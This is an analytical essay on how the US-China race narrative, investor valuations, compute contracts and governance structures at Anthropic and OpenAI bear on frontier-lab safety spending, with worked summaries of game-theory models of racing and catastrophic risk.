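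Investors also react strongly to news about revenue alone. On 8 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion. Many investors had believed it was $70 billion, a figure that came from investors who had tried to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method. Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) called the result a "revenue scare". The Nasdaq index fell 1.4% that day, Nvidia about 3%, Oracle more than 5% and the cloud company CoreWeave more than 7%, according to 鲍. The *Financial Times* report contained no news about China's progress or American policy.

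A national race also can't easily explain why investors recently preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, since both are American and both could benefit from fear of China. Anthropic completed a record listing, while OpenAI had trouble finding the rest of its $20 billion. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, says investors now judge OpenAI against Anthropic's published accounts. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times as high as a year earlier, while OpenAI's had grown by 77%. The race might still explain why investors were willing to put so much into both labs.

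Revenue explains the earlier investments less fully. Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, when the lab had hardly any sales, and Amazon backed Anthropic in 2023, well before Anthropic's rapid growth. Those investments paid for computers and staff, which led to better models and later to customers. If the race story influenced some of the early investors, part of today's revenue indirectly results from it. One reason to doubt that influence is that Sam Altman tried early on to use the story to win government money, but the billions came instead from Microsoft, which also wanted a large customer for its cloud.

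A lab's valuation depends on more than its current revenue. 鲍 reports that the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at only about $150 billion shortly before the listing, less than a tenth of its market value after the first day. The difference depends on beliefs about future growth and profits, which nobody can check yet. The race story has the most room to influence investors through these beliefs, but so does the story that a few companies will dominate the market.

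### Which money the story plausibly explains

The race story is a plausible explanation for a small part of the spending and a larger part of the political support:

| Type of money or help | Do its suppliers cite the race? | How much the story plausibly explains |
|---|---|---|
| Government funds and military contracts | Usually | Much of the money, but the total is small |
| Faster permits, federal land and light regulation | Usually | Much of it, though nobody knows what it is worth |
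| Funds and loans for national strength | Usually | Some, since part of the money would have gone to the same companies anyway |
| Private funding rounds and share sales | Sometimes | Unknown, with revenue explaining more |
| Stakes bought by cloud and chip companies | Seldom | Probably little, since these companies also gain customers |
| Capital spending by cloud companies | Seldom | Probably little directly, but more if the story has kept regulation light |

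The public programmes described above come to less than $30 billion a year, even if Europe spends its €50 billion within five years and China spends its smaller fund in one. That is about 3% of worldwide AI investment, and little of it goes to American frontier labs. The total leaves out many local subsidies and tax breaks. The 3% also does not measure the effect of the race story, because governments would have funded some AI research without it, and some private investors may believe the story but never mention it.

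A good event study could measure part of the race story's hidden effect using days when politicians talked about the race but no important news came out about models or revenue. Such days are hard to find. Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's reply came on a Saturday and a Sunday, so Monday's share prices reflected both. Minute-by-minute prices would help isolate the effect of statements that politicians make while markets are open. Researchers could also check whether American investors react more strongly than investors in countries with no stake in who wins.

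Investment contracts would be better evidence about the largest deals, because they show which outcomes investors are willing to pay for. If cloud companies feared a Chinese victory above all, they might make some payments depend on a lab's lead over Chinese models. Amazon made its $35 billion conditional on a stock-market listing or a technological milestone, and the conditions don't mention such a lead.

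## How do investors and valuations press on a lab?

Whatever persuaded investors to buy shares in a lab, disappointing growth can lower its share price and will make it harder for the lab to raise money, keep its staff and pay for the computers it has ordered. The registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, is the most detailed public evidence of this pressure to grow and of the legal protections a lab can set up against it.

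### What a price of $1.5 trillion assumes

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Suppose an investor who pays that price wants a return of 10% a year for five years, and that Anthropic pays no dividends. The revenue it needs in the fifth year is then:

revenue = V × 1.1⁵ ÷ (k × m)

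Here V is today's valuation, k is the multiple of annual profit that investors will pay for the company in the fifth year, and m is the share of revenue it keeps as profit. If V is $1.5 trillion, the company has to be worth about $2.4 trillion in five years. With k at 25, that requires an annual profit of $97 billion. With m at 25%, that profit requires revenue of $387 billion, nearly as much as Google's parent company took in during 2025.

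Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by 42% a year:

| Valuation today | Revenue needed in the fifth year | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| $750 billion (half the listing price) | $193 billion | 23% |
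| $1.5 trillion (listing price) | $387 billion | 42% |
| $1.75 trillion (after the first day) | $451 billion | 46% |
| $2.7 trillion (one analyst's target) | $696 billion | 59% |

The last row uses the investment bank Needham's target of $150 a share, which Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

Growth of 42% a year would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, whose revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters alone. But the company warned investors that it didn't expect to keep growing at comparable rates and might not grow at all, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). And if Anthropic kept only 10% of its revenue as profit, it would need to grow by 70% a year to justify the listing price.

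The same formula gives a rough estimate of what safety measures cost shareholders. If extra safety work permanently reduced the profit margin from 25% to 24% and brought in no customers, the company's value would fall by 4%, or $60 billion. If a pause delayed all its growth by three months but customers waited, the loss would be about $35 billion. If the pause instead let rivals permanently take a tenth of its sales, the loss would be $150 billion. On these assumptions, investors would lose much less from a delay that every lab shares than from one that only their own lab accepts.

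### Funding rounds and share prices

A private lab that needs more money usually wants new investors to pay at least as much per share as the last ones did. If they pay less, the shares held by staff and earlier investors lose value, and contracts may entitle some of those investors to extra shares. Managers therefore have a reason to release an impressive model or sign a large customer before raising money.

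A listed company's share price changes every few seconds, and much of the movement has little to do with its work. Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* how the valuation discussed for Anthropic fell from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion before the company set a price range. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and were close to $97 about half an hour later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). That fall removed roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars of market value, although Anthropic's models had not changed. A chief executive who tried to follow these price movements would make bad decisions, including about safety.

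The listing also made Anthropic less dependent on its next funding round. According to Anthropic (2026), the company itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, which brought in $79 billion before fees. A lab with that much new money can more easily ignore a bad month in the market than one that has to raise money soon.

### Staff who own shares

AI labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares. Suppose a researcher has been promised 10,000 Anthropic shares, worth $830,000 at the listing price. If the price halves, the lab can let the researcher's pay fall and risk losing them to a rival, or grant another 10,000 shares and dilute everyone else's. Managers therefore have a reason to care about the share price even if outside shareholders have no power over them. Staff may also become less willing to support a costly delay. However, Dina reports that Anthropic's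 employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and those who have sold some have less to lose.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-known case in which investors and a high valuation may have influenced a lab's decisions. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, which put at risk a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The employees had other reasons to support him, including loyalty and the board's failure to explain itself, so nobody can say how much the share sale contributed. But although the board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, it couldn't uphold its decision against the staff and a major investor.

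### Computing bills that come due anyway

Anthropic's contracts for computing power probably put more pressure on it than its share price does. In an amended filing in November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The October version left the total blank, and Mowshowitz had estimated it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some agreements may require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

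Anthropic's computing commitments for the coming year are slightly larger than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. In the first half of 2026, computing took about 55% of its revenue. To keep that share, Anthropic would need about $129 billion of revenue over the coming year, which means growing about 27% every quarter. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, which would require average revenue of about $213 billion at the same share. Growth of 42% a year, the rate that justified the listing price, would bring in an average of only about $185 billion. Anthropic's contracts therefore require slightly faster growth than its investors assume, unless it is willing to spend a larger share of its revenue on computing.

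Anthropic had good commercial reasons to sign them. Rijo reports that it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, and that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Renting at short notice costs much more than getting the same capacity under a multi-year contract. Dario Amodei has said that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten.

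Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise and "can walk at any time", according to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If Anthropic held back a model for a month, it would still owe about $6 billion for that month's computing, and some of the customers whose payments were meant to cover the bill might go elsewhere.

But fixed bills can make safety work cheaper. Once a lab has paid for chips, using them for safety experiments means giving up only their other uses. If it paused a training run, it would free a large amount of computing power for testing at almost no extra cost. The contracts discourage a lab from giving up revenue, but it can still move idle chips to safety research.

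### What Anthropic told its investors

Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless AI takes over building better AI. That reading fits this arithmetic, as does the company's refusal to slow down unless others do too. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that Amodei said in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used the time to advance alignment. But in a television interview that 龙 describes in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he said that companies would have to agree on common safety standards for releases, and perhaps a common pace, with the government involved.

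On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take whatever time it needed to make its systems safe and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). He could keep that promise by delaying a single dangerous model while refusing to slow down overall. That distinction would become hard to maintain if rivals released similar models first.

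A lab's fear of losing to rivals doesn't prove that investors are pressing on it, because a lab owned entirely by its founders would also lose customers if it slowed down alone. High valuations and large contracts make that loss worse, but the filing doesn't identify any decision Anthropic would have made differently at a lower share price.

The filing also treats Anthropic's safety positions as a financial risk. The company's dispute with the government over the supply-chain designation began when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. The company also expected that some customers might delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.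 A district court had largely sided with Anthropic, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and the company asked for a rehearing. The dispute shows that Anthropic was willing to lose some sales for a principle, but it also gives investors a reason to want fewer such disputes.

Anthropic told investors in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal business. If he is right, the listing has already affected what the company says. But it could also make it easier for Anthropic to act on safety, because investors who bought shares after reading these warnings will find it harder to complain when safety work costs them money. Rijo reports that Anthropic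 also warned in the amended filing that it may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatic, AI-driven progress, which would bring extra rules into force.

### Anthropic's three safeguards

Anthropic has three main protections against its shareholders, and each has gaps:

| Safeguard | What it can block | What it can't block |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Legal claims that directors must put shareholders' profit first | Directors who choose growth over safety |
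| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A board that neglects the company's purpose, by replacing most of it | Decisions on which founders and staff together can overrule it |
| Founders' 50.1% vote | Hostile takeovers and shareholder campaigns | Haste by the founders themselves, or staff leaving |

Delaware law gives directors of a public benefit corporation wide freedom to balance profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if directors ignore the public purpose, but members of the public can't. The law therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it. Directors of ordinary companies already have much freedom in daily business, so public benefit status probably matters most when someone offers to buy the company.

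The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. *Bilanz's Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt (2026)* reports that this majority is four of seven and that the Trust can stop some company decisions. The Trust doesn't run the company or set its safety budget, so its influence depends on choosing good directors and learning about problems in time. Its four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

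The Trust also lacked a majority of sitting directors shortly before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted only three directors elected by the Trust, because its fourth seat was empty. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director elected by investors. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The agreement governing the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check exactly how others might dissolve or overrule it. According to Mowshowitz, founders and employees can dissolve or overrule the Trust if they act together.

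Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). That percentage stays the same however many shares the company sells. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share votes in the same proportions as the public. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outsiders couldn't replace all the directors at once.

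The special share pays nothing, but each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $23 billion at the end of the first day. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal interest in the share price, but they might still want a high price so that they can give more to charity.

None of these safeguards protects Anthropic from its suppliers, and a supplier's contract can limit a lab's choices more than a shareholder's vote. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, so they can't elect directors or pass resolutions. But Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, and Google would have a claim to that money whatever the Trust or the founders decided.

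### OpenAI's investors asked for more

OpenAI is better evidence that investors can change how a lab governs itself. Its first for-profit arm, set up in 2019, capped early investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, however, insisted that OpenAI's nonprofit keep control.

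OpenAI's compromise of October 2025 removed the limit on returns and turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them. It held about 26% of the shares at the time, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release. Under the settlement with Delaware, directors making decisions about safety and security must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

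That rule is stricter on paper than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Altman had no voting power like the 50.1% held by Anthropic's founders, so he was less able to resist investors but also, at least in law, easier for a determined board to remove.

OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon's $35 billion investment is conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. The first condition gives OpenAI a strong reason to hurry, and the second comes close to paying it directly for capability research. OpenAI's computing commitments in July were about 13 times its annualised revenue in September, and Anthropic's are also about 13 times its own. Commitments of this relative size put more pressure on OpenAI because its sales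 are growing more slowly and it has had trouble completing its latest funding round.

### Why the pressure may do little harm

Anthropic has enough money to take some risks with its revenue. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised, $131 billion in hand before the listing, and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, points out that $72.4 billion of Anthropic's reported $80.7 billion net loss for that half-year was an accounting charge. Much of the charge came from notes that convert into shares, because the amount Anthropic owes the noteholders rises with the company's value.

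With the proceeds of the listing, Anthropic would have about $210 billion. Spending an extra $10 billion a year on safety for five years would use less than a quarter of that. Alternatively, the full amount would cover its computing commitments for a little over two years without any revenue. Anthropic couldn't safely promise the same money for both, but a lab with reserves this large can't plausibly attribute a small safety budget to a lack of money.

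The founders have also done things most shareholders wouldn't choose. Anthropic matched employees' donations and put about 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. Investors knew this and still paid more than the original price range.

A high valuation might make a lab more careful, because it has more to lose. The economist Michael Keeley found in 1990 that American banks with more valuable franchises held more capital as a cushion against losses. If Anthropic faced a 1% chance each year of an accident that would wipe out its $1.5 trillion value, its shareholders should be willing to spend up to about $15 billion a year to remove that risk. But shareholders can lose no more than their investment. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, so most of the harm could fall on people who own no shares.

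Business customers give labs another reason to invest in safety. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million each. Customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they had then. A bank that lets an AI agent work on its systems wants to know that the agent won't delete records or leak secrets, and it can move to another lab if it stops trusting the product. Cutting the tests for such failures would therefore hurt a lab's business as well as safety.

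But customers have less reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biology students complain online that the model is useless to them. Customers also gain little from research into whether future models might conceal their aims, especially if rival labs can use the results for free. Sales can support a large budget for reliability while this research still depends on what the founders, the Trust and the staff are willing to fund.

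## Does racing reduce safety in theory?

A lab under pressure to grow could cut other costs or raise more money instead of cutting safety. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of when a competitor would choose to give up safety for speed. In most of them, racing makes a disaster more likely. Their results differ on what effect extra money has, whether more competitors increase the risk, and whether greater danger would slow the race. The models mainly address the last step of the claim, that pressure leads labs to reduce safety.

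### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some ability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

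The model also includes "enmity", e, which measures how much each team dislikes a rival's victory. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

A simplified illustration with two equally able labs shows how this works. Lab A chooses safety a and lab B chooses safety b. Lab A wins with probability

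P = 1/2 + k(b − a)

where k measures how much a lab gains by cutting safety. If k is 2, a lab that is 0.1 less safe than its rival wins 70% of the time. Lab A's expected payoff is

U = P × a + (1 − P) × b × (1 − e)

If lab A becomes slightly safer, it gains at rate P, because it is more likely to avoid a disaster when it wins. But its chance of winning falls at rate k, and each lost win costs it a − b(1 − e). It therefore stops adding safety when

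P = k[a − b(1 − e)]

The labs are identical, so in the symmetric equilibrium both choose the same safety s and each wins half the time. The condition becomes 1/2 = kes, which gives

s = 1/(2ke)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With k = 2, the results are:

| Enmity e | Safety s | Chance of disaster | Each lab's expected payoff | Payoff if both were completely safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 |
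| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.125 | 0.5 |

When e is 0.5, each lab would double its expected payoff if both chose complete safety. But a lab that did so alone would always lose to a rival that kept its safety level at 0.5. High enmity doesn't always make labs reduce safety. If k were 0.5, even labs with the maximum enmity of 1 would choose complete safety, because cutting corners would gain them too little speed.

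The illustration is a special case of a formula that Armstrong and colleagues derived for n teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own. Safety in their model is s = µ/(en), where µ is the range over which ability varies. The two-lab case sets n = 2 and µ = 1/k. If there are five teams, with µ = 0.5 and e = 1, safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

The teams are less safe when they know something about ability than when they know nothing. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's ability. It rises to 78% if each team knows only its own, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If both teams know both abilities, it is 67%.

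### How a story about China could change the numbers

The race story could raise or lower enmity, e, depending on which rival a lab's managers think they are racing. If they came to believe that a rival nation would use AI to dominate the world, and e rose from 0.5 to 1, safety in the illustration would halve. But the leading American labs' closest competitors are mostly American too. Managers who fear China might mind less about losing to another American lab, which would lower enmity between the American labs.

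A larger prize has the same effect as higher enmity, but only if the loser does not share in it. Suppose a lab values a disaster at 0, losing safely at 50 and winning at 100, so that e is 0.5. If a story doubles the value of winning to 200 but not the value of losing, e rises to 0.75, and with k = 2 safety falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If the lab instead comes to expect an extra 100 whoever wins, winning is worth 200 and losing 150, so e falls to 0.25 and both labs choose complete safety. A story in which AI cures diseases for everyone could therefore make a race safer, while one in which the winner dominates makes it more dangerous.

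The race story could also make a rival seem closer. In the version of the model where every team knows every team's ability, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e at 1, a leader that believes its lead has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.2 halves its safety, even if the belief is wrong. This supports Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's view that a comfortable lead allows more caution. It also means that exaggerating China's progress could be dangerous.

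How long a lead lasts depends partly on how much the follower learns from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind another and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it would have less and less to copy. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These figures depend on an assumed scenario, but they show why it matters how much Chinese labs rely on distillation.

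Gan also finds that some rules that make the leading country's own AI safer can increase the danger to the world. These rules slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems too.

### What extra money does

The labs in these examples have no budgets, so the examples can't show what happens when investors give labs more money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

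If a fixed pool of resources is spread across more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. UChicago News reported this result, which concerns the number of firms rather than the amount of money.

The effect of more money per firm depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical market size:

| | Below the critical size | Above the critical size |
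|---|---|---|
| Value a firm expects from achieving AGI | Positive | Negative |
| Effect of more resources per firm on AGI's arrival | Sooner | Sooner |
| Effect of more resources per firm on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives | Lower | Higher |

A plausible reason for the difference is that below the critical size a firm has something valuable to protect. If it is already moving fast, another dollar may do more to protect its prize than to help it win. Above the critical size, the firm would rather see AGI delayed. But if its rivals also have more money, they will probably reach AGI soon whatever it does, so it has less reason to hold back because doing so delays AGI less.

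More investment might therefore make AI safer if it enlarges the budgets of a few existing labs, but would probably make it more dangerous if it creates many new ones. Much of the recent investment in independent labs has gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits the first case better. But nobody knows the critical size for the real industry, and in both cases governments would have less time to prepare.

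A lower risk of catastrophe also doesn't imply a higher safety share, since a lab's safety spending can grow while its share falls.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

A firm might keep building AGI even if it expects that doing so will leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026) reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

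Suppose AI built today has a 40% chance of being safe. A firm values its own safe victory at 100 and a rival's at 0, and a catastrophe costs every firm the same amount whoever causes it:

| Cost of a catastrophe | Expected payoff if the firm builds first | Expected payoff if its rival builds first | Gain from being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | −60 | 40 |
| 1,000 | −560 | −600 | 40 |
| 10,000 | −5,960 | −6,000 | 40 |

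In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan describes firms that would rather nobody built the AI, but that want to be first if somebody is going to. Tan calls the conditions under which they deploy AI at an expected loss the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe a hundred times worse increases the expected loss from deployment but doesn't change the gain from being first, so this region grows with the severity of the catastrophe. Tan therefore expects that smaller AI disasters wouldn't persuade competitors to slow down.

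The argument depends on the rival building equally dangerous AI if the firm doesn't. If the firm's restraint led its rival to hold back too, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −60, and a worse catastrophe would be a stronger reason to wait. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found this when competitors decide whether to start a race. Cooperation can then last if the harm from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan's model, by contrast, starts after the race has begun.

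Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, which makes more sense for a military contest than a commercial one. Leading AI models can lose customers to newer ones within weeks, so a lab that comes second may soon get another chance. If second place in the example were worth 30, the gain from being first would fall from 40 to 28.

Believing that China will never slow down could therefore put American labs in the suicide region, even if that belief is false. The argument depends more on this belief than on any particular estimate of the danger.

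### How much faster do labs go when they race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition between labs might speed up development. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work behind new AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each put 5% of their compute into safety, choose a share for capability research and use the rest to serve customers. The danger grows as AI becomes more capable, but a year of safety research cuts it to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

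When the labs race, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research. They reach the end in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule instead sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff, that share is 0.06%, reaching the end takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

To see why the difference is so large, consider a lab deciding whether to take one more month. Gan calls the resulting reduction in danger the value of a month, V. Under the common rule, labs accept the delay if V is at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount future money. A racing lab accepts it only if

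V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab needs a reduction of about 8.3% a month, 33 times the reduction needed under the common rule.

The contest for the prize raises the requirement by 7.5 percentage points. The shared hazard adds another half a point, because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The two reinforce each other, so the effect of removing each depends on which goes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Removing the shared hazard first cuts it to 33%, and then removing the contest lowers it to 6%.

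| Contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The race story would most naturally enter this model through the prize. In the next table, one thing changes in each row and the sensitivity κ stays the same, except where the contest is removed:

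| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, prize is half of industry value | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize is a quarter of industry value | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Prize is three quarters of industry value | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Prize doesn't depend on who arrives first | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |

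Investors could make labs more impatient for returns. Gan assumes that labs discount future money at only 3% a year. If investors made them use 10%, the required reduction in danger would rise from 8.3% to 10% a month. Increasing the prize from half to three quarters of industry value would raise the required reduction to 12%. In this model, investors' beliefs about the prize can matter more than how soon they want their money back.

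Gan fixes safety's share of total compute at 5% in this model, so racing doesn't change it. Racing does harm by leaving less time to learn. It also changes safety's share of research compute, which is about 9% when labs race and almost 99% under the common rule. An outsider who measured only safety's share of total compute would see no effect of racing.

The results depend heavily on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, then chose κ to produce that share, which is partly why the contest looks so important.

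The model can't produce that behaviour if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though those estimates aren't specifically about very rapid progress. There is also no reason to wait if safety research doesn't reduce the danger. Slower development would then only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, so even labs under a common rule wouldn't slow down. I trust the direction of these results much more than the figure of 69 months.

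Gan also finds that audits, minimum safety shares and restraint by one lab slow labs much less than a common rule does, but that publishing all findings immediately could in theory slow them as much as the rule.

### When rivals hold back on their own

Competitors that can respond to each other may slow down without a binding rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

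What the firms do depends on the hazard rate, which measures how quickly a disaster becomes likely once they are ahead of safety. The cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, they come to 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both firms race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both may race or both may keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
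| Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety can last, but racing whatever happens can't |

In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep firms from racing. Each firm advances only as fast as safety does, because it expects its rival to start racing if it goes faster. If one firm is ahead, it may even let the other catch up so that both can slow down. But if safety is already far behind, the leader may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

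Greater danger therefore helps to stop a race in this model but not in Tan's, mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can affect what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide if American restraint would make Chinese labs more cautious, and Tan's is better if Chinese labs would carry on regardless.

Fiercer rivalry can make restraint easier or harder. If β rises to 1.5, a rival's progress hurts a firm more, and the lower cutoff falls to 0.25. Restraint becomes possible at lower levels of danger because firms gain less from racing together. But a secret lead also becomes more valuable. If firms can hide new models for a while, a cheater can get ahead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint can then survive only if that delay is short or the danger is high.

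The model closest to the race story, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is about trust between two firms. Each firm can permanently stop developing AI but suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops. Each would stop if it knew the other would too, but it learns of the other's decision only after a delay. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels, they might stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two firms that are each willing to stop if the other does seldom race forever.

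When Treasury Secretary Bessent says the Chinese won't pause, he is describing China as the kind of rival that never stops. If leaders on both sides believed this about each other, they could race to disaster even if both would rather stop and no investors were involved.

More information helps sustain restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* but increases danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, the older model, choose their safety level once, so they only learn from the information how close the contest is. Information is more useful to firms that can respond to what they see, but it can still do harm. When trust is intermediate, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

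### When more competitors make things safer

More rivals don't always increase the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models competitors that decide how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, competitors with more powerful technology are more likely to win a prize.

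A competitor in a crowd gains less by loosening its restrictions, because one small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. If a competitor's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology, the pressure to loosen restrictions is

(N − 1)v / [N(N + v)]

where N is the number of competitors and v is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. The formula gives these results:

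| Competitors | Prize is a tenth of the loss | Prize equals the loss | Prize is ten times the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.167 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.167 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.45 |

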